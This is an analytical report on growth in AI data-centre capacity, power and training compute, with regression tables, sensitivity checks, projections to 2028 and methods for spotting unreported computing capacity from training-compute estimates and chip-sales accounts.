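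The growth rates ranged from 2.3x a year at the 5th percentile (doubling every 10 months) to 5.1x at the 95th (doubling every 5.1 months). If scatter around the line were the only source of uncertainty, the 90% interval would be much narrower, from 2.9x to 3.7x a year.

Perturbing the records and reselecting them both widen the range. If the same nine stages stayed in the series every time, errors of this size would give a range of roughly 2.5x to 4.3x. The rest of the spread probably comes from simulations in which a different site ranks first. A site that ranked third in the published estimates may rank first if a simulation raises its capacity by a third and moves its opening date two months earlier.

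Epoch AI describes the result as "an illustrative range rather than a true confidence interval". The design of the simulation suggests several reasons. The range depends on error sizes that the researchers chose by judgement. The simulation adds random error to published estimates that already contain errors. It also does not account for sites missing from the database. Some of these problems make the range too wide and others make it too narrow, so there is no simple correction.

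The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty becomes large when the line is extended far beyond the data. Suppose the line still passes through 303,000 H100-equivalents in August 2025, the average date of the data, and only the growth rate changes. At 2.3x a year it reaches 2.2 million on 1 January 2028, and at 5.1x it reaches 15 million. The prediction interval for the same day is 3.5 to 7.6 million. For a site that opened in 2025, the growth rate hardly matters because there are data close by on both sides.

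### What moves the baseline

The table below shows how changing one thing about the data affects the trend line. The values are recalculated from the published rows, and the two missed sites are invented.

| Change to the data | Growth per year | Baseline on 6 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3x | 1.32 million |
| Leave out Papillion | 3.1x | 1.25 million |
| Start in February 2025 | 2.8x | 1.15 million |
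| Reduce New Carlisle's capacity by a factor of 1.3 | 3.1x | 1.13 million |
| Add a missed site with 250,000 from October 2024 | 2.8x | 1.18 million |
| Add a missed site with 600,000 from January 2026 | 3.5x | 1.48 million |
| Add Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 from June 2026 | 3.4x | 1.45 million |

None of these changes moves the November 2026 baseline by more than 15%, which is well inside the prediction interval. They matter more by January 2028, when the resulting lines range from 3.7 million to 6.2 million.

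The start date has a surprisingly large effect on the trend line, given that it involves only the first two rows. The database goes back to 2019, but Epoch AI thinks it is likely to cover the true leaders only from 2024 to 2028. Within that period, Epoch AI chose to start when the AI investment boom that followed ChatGPT began to produce finished data centres. This is sensible, but a series that starts at the beginning of a boom will tend to show fast growth. From February 2025 onwards, the record grew 2.8x a year, doubling every eight months.

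Removing any one row leaves the growth rate between 3.1x and 3.4x, so the result doesn't depend on any single estimate. A mistake about one site can still affect several rows. If New Carlisle's capacity were lower by a factor of 1.3, its December 2025 stage would no longer be a record, and four other stages would become records, including one at Colossus 1 in July 2025 and one at Colossus 2 in April 2026. The series would have twelve rows and a slightly gentler slope.

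A missing site affects the estimated growth rate only if it was the world's largest at some point, and the direction of the error depends on when it opened. Omitting such a site from 2024 makes the early record too low and the estimated growth too fast, while omitting one from 2026 makes the estimated growth too slow.

Epoch AI says that at least one record is probably missing, most likely outside the United States, because the database prioritises American sites. The known foreign sites were well below the record. In January 2026, when the record was 470,000 H100-equivalents, the DayOne campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia had 280,000, and the Chinese sites were smaller.

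Every site that held the power record in Epoch AI's September data was already in its June 2026 database. In late 2025 the database had 13 large American sites, which Epoch AI estimated held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The June analysis estimated coverage at 26% for the end of March, and by September coverage had reached 44%, with 86 sites. The additions included QTS's Richmond campus in Virginia and VNET's site at Bayin Ulanqab in China. If many record holders had been missing in June, the researchers would probably have found at least one while adding so many sites. However, they search hardest where sites are easiest to find, so this is weak evidence about any site whose owner tried to hide it.

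### The longer trend since 2019

Pilz and colleagues measured growth over a longer period and got a slower rate. They began with more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and narrowed these to 389 well-documented systems that were confirmed to be running. Of those, 57 had ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. A regression on the 57 gave growth of 2.5x a year in 16-bit performance, a doubling every nine months. The 90% confidence interval is only 2.4x to 2.7x, because 57 points over six years determine a slope much more precisely than nine points over 22 months.

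They also separated this growth into two parts. The number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6x a year, and so did the performance of each chip:

1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56

Summit, an American government machine that led in January 2019, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Between those dates, the A100 replaced the V100, and the H100 then replaced the A100. Across all AI chips, 16-bit performance improved by only about 1.38x a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the faster growth in leading systems to their owners' preference for the best chips available.

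Part of the gap between 2.5x and 3.3x comes from who owned the machines. In the longer dataset, the leading company systems grew 2.7x a year and the leading public ones 1.9x, and all nine records since August 2024 belong to companies. The two analyses also track different sets of machines, because a top-ten regression includes some that never ranked first in the world. They use different number formats too, but this has little effect on growth rates.

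The choice of machines can matter even more than the choice of period. The 50-fold gap that Pilz and colleagues found between Summit and Colossus built up over about six years, or about 1.9x a year. That rate is low because Summit was unusually large for its time. The same dataset therefore gives growth of about 1.9x a year for the leading system and 2.5x for the top ten. The researchers also found several systems from 2017 and 2018 far above their later trend, and could not tell whether these had been the largest in the world or whether their early data had gaps.

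Small differences in growth rate become large over time. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate to a leading system in June 2030 with 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit operations, 2 million chips and a power requirement of 9 GW. That computing performance equals about 20 million H100s at their 16-bit rate, while the line through the nine recent records would reach more than 90 million by then. Neither line is much use for 2030, but for a site that opens in 2026 or early 2027 the recent records are the better baseline because they cover the same companies and the same kind of building.

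### The power record

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a similar analysis of electrical power. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its table has six past records:

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Aug 2024 | Papillion | 237 |
| 17 Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 |
| 23 Jun 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| 23 Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
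| 23 Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| 15 Jun 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |

A regression on these rows gives 2.28x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.9x to 2.7x. Changing the unit from computing capacity to power lowers the growth rate by about a third. It also changes which sites count as the largest. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus both held the record for computing capacity but never for power. Colossus 1 became the largest site by computing capacity in September 2024 with 139 MW, well below Papillion's 237 MW.

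Capacity is power multiplied by capacity per megawatt, so the growth factors multiply in the same way. Dividing one by the other gives the implied growth in computing capacity per watt:

3.27 ÷ 2.28 = 1.43

This is close to the 1.34x a year that Pilz and colleagues measured from 2019 to 2025, when the power needs of leading systems doubled every year. The agreement is weak evidence, because each line is fitted to so few points that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2x to 1.7x.

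Capacity per watt jumps when a site with newer or more efficient chips takes the lead, and stays flat while the existing leader expands. Papillion had about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt in August 2024, Colossus 1 had about 720 a month later, and Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in June 2026. New Carlisle had between 750 and 760 at each of its three records, because Amazon kept adding the same kind of chip.

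### Scheduled records to 2028

Epoch AI's June table also lists five future records, based on current construction and owners' plans. The regression did not use them, so they are a second indication of where the record is heading. The last column is again a recalculation.

| Scheduled date | Site | H100-equivalents | Trend baseline | Multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Jun 2026 | New Carlisle | 820,000 | 850,000 | 0.96 |
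| 1 Jul 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 880,000 | 1.25 |
| 1 Oct 2027 | Goodnight | 2.0 million | 3.9 million | 0.51 |
| 15 Nov 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.5 million | 0.78 |
| 1 Jan 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 5.2 million | 0.71 |

From this schedule, Epoch AI concluded that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If Colossus 2 stayed at 1.1 million, the record would fall to less than 30% of the baseline just before Goodnight opened. Epoch AI expected a return to trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion were finished, but both sites would still be well below the line, though inside the prediction interval. If nothing larger than Hyperion opened by early April 2028, the record would be down to about half the baseline again.

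They also reviewed every known site that could plausibly become the largest, and judged that the record was unlikely to grow faster than the current trend through 2028. Delays are more common than early openings. But a list of known projects becomes less complete the further ahead it extends, because some of the sites that will open in two years are still unannounced. This may partly explain the shortfall in late 2027.

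Several entries have changed since June. New Carlisle's next stage slipped from 21 June to 19 October in Epoch AI's September schedule, so the site never took the capacity record. Colossus 2's June stage opened about two weeks early. In August, Epoch AI projected that a third building would raise Colossus 2 to 1,824,000 H100-equivalents and 1,531 MW by February 2027. That projection is partly uncertain because the permanent cooling equipment would support only about 1,390 MW, and mobile coolers would have to cover the rest.

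By late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW, which put it back ahead of New Carlisle by power. The increase is almost exactly half of the one that the August entry had projected for February, so part of the third building may have opened early. The new figure is about 3% above the June trend line. If the rest of the projected increase arrives on time, the record in February 2027 will be 96% of the baseline. It would have been 59% on the June schedule, which included no further expansion at Colossus 2.

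Prometheus has fallen behind schedule, and Cedar Rapids may have too. In the June table, Prometheus was due to pass 1.0 million H100-equivalents on 1 October 2026, but its late-November figure is 770,000. The same table lists a first stage of 990,000 opening at Cedar Rapids on 15 November, but the site is not among the five largest in Epoch AI's November list, where the fifth has 769,000. The first stage may be late or smaller than planned, or the database may not include it yet because the scheduled date was so recent. Abilene has met its schedule, with just over 1.0 million in November.

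The projected return to trend also depends on better chips. In September, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 1,676 MW of IT power in January 2028. Combined with the June capacity estimate, that implies about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly twice the figure for Colossus 2 in June 2026. Cedar Rapids would need at least as many per megawatt, because it is not among the five largest planned sites by power in Epoch AI's November ranking, and the fifth largest has 1,531 MW. If either owner installs older chips, the site could use all its planned power and still fall far short of its scheduled computing capacity.

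Without more efficient chips, the scheduled sites would fall even further behind the trend. In the September schedule, the power record rises from 1,531 MW at Colossus 2 in February 2027 to 2,263 MW at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in May 2028. That is about 1.4x a year, compared with 2.3x so far. The fitted trend line for power reaches about 4,600 MW by then. Either the owners of the largest sites are about to slow down, or some of the sites that will hold the record in 2028 are not yet on the list.

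## Growth in the compute of the largest training runs

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year since 2020, compared with 3.3x a year for the capacity of the largest site. An analyst can also use a model's training compute to check for missing capacity. If no known set of chips could have done that many operations in a reasonable time, the list of known chips must be incomplete. This inference is only as reliable as the estimate of training compute, which is often much less certain than the estimate of a site's size.

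### Two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Researchers estimate training compute either from the model and its data or from the hardware. Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, for them to use both methods.

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass needs two operations per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another for the error it passes back to the layer before.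 That makes six operations in total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper that uses a smaller Llama model to predict defects in 3D printing. The formula gives

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap between this figure and the one calculated from the token count is probably due to rounding in the number of tokens, since 15.6 trillion tokens would give Meta's figure exactly.

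The factor of six is an approximation. An NVIDIA benchmarking guide puts one sequence of 8,192 tokens at 2.17 × 10^16 operations, about 9% more than the formula gives. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. The formula omits these comparisons because they have no parameters of their own.

The hardware method starts from chip-hours. Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. If Meta used 16-bit numbers, for which an H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s, the chips could have done at most

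30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Large runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak throughput, according to the *Estimation* section of Epoch AI's database documentation. That gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.4 × 10^25 at 40%. Meta's disclosed compute budget implies a utilisation of about 35%.

The two methods agree well here only because Meta disclosed so much. Utilisation varies more widely across the field. Epoch AI cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. It therefore prefers to count operations when it knows the number of parameters and tokens.

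Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters, so the formula should use the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token, counting all the parameters would overstate training compute by a factor of 20.

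### Reinforcement learning and borrowed compute

The formula works best for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. Developers have to generate all those attempts, including any they later discard.

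Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on a quarter of them. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and training on the selected quarter takes 1.5 × 10^23. An estimate based only on the tokens used for training would miss more than half the compute. The hardware method avoids this problem, but a typical utilisation rate from pre-training may be too high, because chips usually spend longer waiting for data from memory when they generate text one token at a time.

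Until developers began releasing reasoning models around September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for all later training (post-training), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers can scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months.

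Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from a model's main training compute, and it relies partly on how developers describe each stage. Two companies that did the same training could therefore have different recorded totals if they described it differently.

Developers can also use one model's outputs to train another. *ÜberWeb* gives the training compute of Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smallest models, as 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. But *AdditiveLLM* notes that Meta used outputs from models with 8 and 70 billion parameters when pre-training it. If both larger models processed all 9 trillion training tokens, running them took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 26 times the figure for the small model. This excludes the compute used to train the two larger models.

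### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not usually publish parameter counts, training tokens or chip-hours for their leading models, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that would correspond to the closed model's score.

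Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with an actual 3.8 × 10^25, while the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. The method does not work for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on the extra computing they use while answering.

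The database labels each record with a confidence level. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate 90% of the time. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 30 for "Speculative". By comparison, the estimates of IT power for data centres are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

### The trend since 2010

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training compute had grown 4–5x a year from 2010 to May 2024. It reached this range by fitting lines to several groups of models, including "notable" and "frontier" models. Notable models have many citations, a record score, historical importance or wide use. Frontier models were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

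| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6x) |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7x) |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9x) |
| Frontier, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1x) |
| Ten largest language models at release | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3x) |

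The top-ten rule includes runners-up, unlike the data-centre record series. This gives the regression more points, so one exceptional model has less influence. The rule also avoids a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, which only a few models could reach in 2023 but many could later. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with every cut-off from the largest model alone to the top 20 and found similar growth rates.

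The results were more sensitive to two other choices. A line with a bend around 2018 fitted the frontier models better than a straight one in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, so growth had slowed. The estimated size of the slowdown depended on whether the data included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from Google DeepMind that used far more compute than other models of their time. Including them makes earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulated games. That reason is harder to apply to newer models, because a growing share of language models' training compute also goes into generating their own attempts at tasks.

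As a further check, the researchers extended the trend from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Growth of 4x a year predicted 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 5x predicted 3 × 10^25. Their estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test, because the data behind the 4–5x range already included GPT-4. With only data from before GPT-3, the growth rate could have been anywhere from 3.2x to 6.9x a year, depending on the group of models. Those rates would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, almost a ninefold range.

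More recently, Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4–6x. In November 2026, its *Trends in AI* gave the same rate, a doubling every 5.2 months, for the five largest models at any time. It also reported that compute had grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Growth of that size takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, or from January 2020 to autumn 2025. The trend may therefore include few models from 2026.

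### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI also divided the growth since 2018 into three parts, using 63 frontier models:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for the same set of models. Many models lack one or more of the three figures, so each factor's growth rate comes from a slightly different subset. Better utilisation may explain some of the remaining gap. It seemed to improve by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had an estimate.

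Multiplying the first and last rows gives annual growth of 2.4x in the computing capacity used for a single run, close to the 2.5x that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers. Training compute has grown faster than this capacity mainly because companies have made training runs longer.

They cannot keep doing this indefinitely, even if the chips never fail. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer that wants as much training compute as possible for its money by a fixed deadline. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but starting later lets the developer buy better chips. If the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at the deadline achieves compute proportional to

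L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the yearly rate of improvement. At the assumed rate of hardware improvement, 0.281 a year, that is about 3.6 years, so better chips alone do little to limit how long training runs last.

Training methods also improve, and a developer may be unable to adopt better ones once a run has started. Including this improvement, estimated at 0.541 a year, raises g to 0.822 and cuts the best length to about 15 months. Delaying an 18-month run by one month loses 5.6% of its training time but gains almost 7% from better hardware and methods, so waiting is better. For a 12-month run, the same delay loses 8.3%, which is more than the gain, so starting at once is better. If budgets also grow quickly and the developer cannot add chips during the run, the best length falls to 6.5 months.

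With newer estimates, Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of a training run at about nine months. It assumes that methods improve 3x a year and that a dollar buys 1.35x more computing each year. The rate for methods could be from 2x to 6x, so the limit could be from 6 to 14 months. Since 2020, frontier language models have trained for 1.4x longer each year, which would bring them to the limit around May 2027. The 90% interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached the limit.

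The argument for limiting the length of training runs assumes that developers want as much effective compute as possible by a given date. A company that updates the same model for years, or wants to release one quickly to match a competitor, might choose a different length. But the argument is strong for the largest run in the world, because a competitor that started later with better methods could overtake a very long run before it finished.

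If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in their compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could offset this for a while by using more of their existing chips for training. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI suggests that leading companies could sustain 5x growth for another one to two years by moving more of their capacity to training.

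### Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, but that entry may have been out of date, because the same list had New Carlisle as the largest data centre three months after Colossus 2 had overtaken it. There are few estimates for the closed models of 2026.

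The Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest on the list, is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, but warns that its figures rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. It started from what was known about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up. Performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many hours would require 57% utilisation at the 16-bit peak rate, which is above the usual range. At 40% utilisation, the same hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the run, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

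The training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's test scores, but cost figures suggest about three times as much. In an illustration, Epoch AI put the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. Grok 4 cost about $490 million, and at the same price per operation GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher figure also fits a remark by OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump, since ten times the estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

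Until GPT-5, each new generation of GPT used about 100 times more compute than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue this trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning had become so effective that OpenAI could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, and OpenAI did not yet have the time, data or spare compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Its total spending on R&D compute still rose, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

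The best models were therefore no longer the ones from the largest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while growth of 5x a year would have multiplied it by 56. The 5x trend describes the runs that used the most compute, some of which produced models that were not especially good. Epoch AI expected leading models to return to the trend once developers had learned to scale up the new methods, but warned that a lack of suitable data could prevent this.

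### How missing models affect the trend

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of its estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It gave no figure for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trend line for the largest runs increasingly depends on companies such as Meta and xAI that disclose more about their training.

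Missing models can bias the trend line in either direction. If the largest runs of recent years have no compute estimates, smaller models take their places in the top ten and growth appears too slow. Estimating the missing compute from test scores can make growth appear too fast. As training methods improve, a new model needs less compute to reach a given score, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates its compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its scores for this reason.

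Missing data can also look like a slowdown. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute record for a single training run grew 4.3x a year. If Grok 4 were still the largest run in November 2026, average growth since GPT-3 would have fallen to 3.2x a year. If the record had instead grown 5x a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Published estimates cannot distinguish between these cases, because a company that had trained such a model would not have to publish its compute.

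The regression does not show this uncertainty, because the fitted line continues at its old slope when no new estimates are added. A baseline for training compute in late 2026 is therefore mostly an extrapolation from models released by 2025.

### The largest run that known sites allow

Satellite images and permits cannot show how much compute a company has used on a model, but they do help to set an upper limit. Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026. If its owner had used all of it for one 90-day run with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the training compute would have been

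1.1 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds = 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about seven times the estimate for Grok 4. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) used a similar calculation to find that Fairwater Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days, or about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The formula above gives about a quarter less, 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, for the 370,000 H100-equivalents in the record series.

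Each assumption can change the limit considerably:

| Change to the assumptions | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| 30% utilisation | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 50% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^27 |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the November figure | 4.6 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit numbers throughout | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| A second site of the same size | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| A nine-month run | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation and nine months | 2.5 × 10^28 |

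In its study of whether AI scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI considers training runs of up to nine months. The 8-bit rows assume that utilisation stays the same, although it may fall in practice. Single runs beyond about 10^28 FLOP may also be limited by how quickly chips can exchange data, which is the subject of Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

The limit should use the capacity that existed during training. A 90-day run on Colossus 2 at its June size could not have ended before mid-September 2026, and a nine-month run that began there in June would not end until March 2027. For a model that finished training in mid-June, a fairer basis is the 690,000 H100-equivalents that New Carlisle had reached in March, which gives a limit of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

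In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. On the assumptions above, Colossus 2 could reach that threshold in 27 days. It is less clear whether outsiders would have enough information to settle the question.

### When a model would imply unseen capacity

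Suppose a credible estimate put a new model's training compute at 10^28 FLOP. Training it in 90 days would take 3.3 million H100-equivalents, three times what Colossus 2 had in June 2026. The developer might have a large undiscovered site, but four other explanations are more ordinary.

The largest training run may have combined several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way because, according to its chief system architect, one cluster did not have enough compute. Google did the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Leading developers also have far more capacity than any one site provides. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Its figures imply that the three had more than 3 million H100-equivalents in total, an average of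 over a million each, while the largest single site had 470,000.

The developer may also have used 8-bit numbers, which would halve the requirement to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the run also lasted six months, it would need about 800,000, fewer than Colossus 2 had in June.

Finally, the estimate may be wrong. If it belonged in the "Speculative" category, the true value could be as low as 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than the estimate for Grok 4.

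Grok 3 shows how easily this test can give a false alarm. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the estimate as high-precision. When xAI released the model in February 2025, the largest known site was Colossus 1, which had held 100,000 H100-equivalents since September 2024. On the assumptions used above, 90 days there would give 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Applied strictly, the test would therefore have suggested that a third of the compute came from an unknown source, although a 135-day run at Colossus 1 would account for all of it and xAI had 168 days between the opening of the full site and the release.

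A model's training compute would be strong evidence of unseen capacity only if it were too large for known capacity even on generous assumptions. A reasonable threshold for a single site in 2026 is 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, the last row of the table. Because an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, it would have to be around 7.6 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 150 times Grok 4's training compute, to clearly exceed that threshold. A hidden site the size of Colossus 2 could train a very large model with far less compute than that.

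The test works better for a single developer than for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers, and an analyst could use these totals instead of the capacity of the largest site. Using the totals rules out the explanation that the developer combined its own sites, though the totals are uncertain.

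The test is most sensitive for a developer with little known capacity. Huawei's campus at Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, assuming its chips run 16-bit numbers at half their 8-bit speed. If Huawei trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, that would be four times what the campus could do in such a run. Huawei might have used 8-bit numbers for six months, rented chips elsewhere or used several smaller sites, and an investigator could check each of these explanations. The missing capacity would be about 240,000 H100-equivalents, far too little to be noticeable in the trend for the world's largest data centre.

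## Total chip sales as a second baseline

A handful of companies design nearly all the world's AI chips, and most of them publish accounts, so an analyst can estimate the world's total AI computing capacity without locating any data centres. Subtracting the capacity at known sites leaves a remainder that would include any unreported data centres, along with a great deal of ordinary capacity.

### From company accounts to chip counts

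Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, to which Epoch AI has since added the Chinese designer Cambricon. For companies that sell chips openly, the calculation for each type of chip is

H100-equivalents sold = revenue ÷ average price × (peak rate ÷ peak rate of an H100)

Nvidia's sales are the best documented, because it reports its AI hardware revenue every quarter and its executives usually say roughly how much came from each chip generation. In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, its new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip. At $37,000 each, $11 billion corresponds to about 297,000 chips. Epoch AI then converts Nvidia's financial quarters to calendar quarters by assuming steady sales. Of that quarter's 91 days, 65 fell in 2024, which gives 212,000 chips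 for the last quarter of 2024. The database lists 201,000, probably because Epoch AI first subtracts a little revenue for software and cloud services. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the database's figure comes to 508,000 H100-equivalents.

Converting sales to H100 equivalents matters because chip counts alone can mislead. In 2024 Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s, a chip it had slowed down to comply with American export rules for China. Measured by 8-bit operations per second, they equal only 144,000 H100s.

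In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed total sales of 4 million chips from the older Hopper generation and 3 million from Blackwell, excluding China. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch AI considers the results close enough for its purposes, but the Blackwell gap is large for anyone looking for hidden capacity. It is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all of Colossus 2 in June 2026.

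The other companies disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its managers have said that 65–70% of such revenue comes from custom chips. The paper estimates Google's share of the custom-chip revenue, then divides it by a TPU price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' estimates, which range from 200,000 to 450,000 for Ascend 910B chips shipped in 2024.

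The original estimate for Amazon came partly from data centres. You et al. counted about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle and a second site in Mississippi, judged that these were roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, and so estimated a total of 2.5 million. Subtracting the known sites from that total would only reproduce the assumption that half the chips were elsewhere. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a figure that Amazon has disclosed, which makes the subtraction more meaningful.

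Most of the database's 90% intervals for one type of chip in one quarter extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Random errors partly cancel when the estimates are added up, but an error in Nvidia's average price would affect most of the total.

### The installed stock and quarterly additions

Additions are the chips sold in one quarter. The stock is everything sold so far, less whatever has worn out. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, so its stock is really a running total of sales since 2022. These figures are summed from the table that accompanied its January 2026 analysis:

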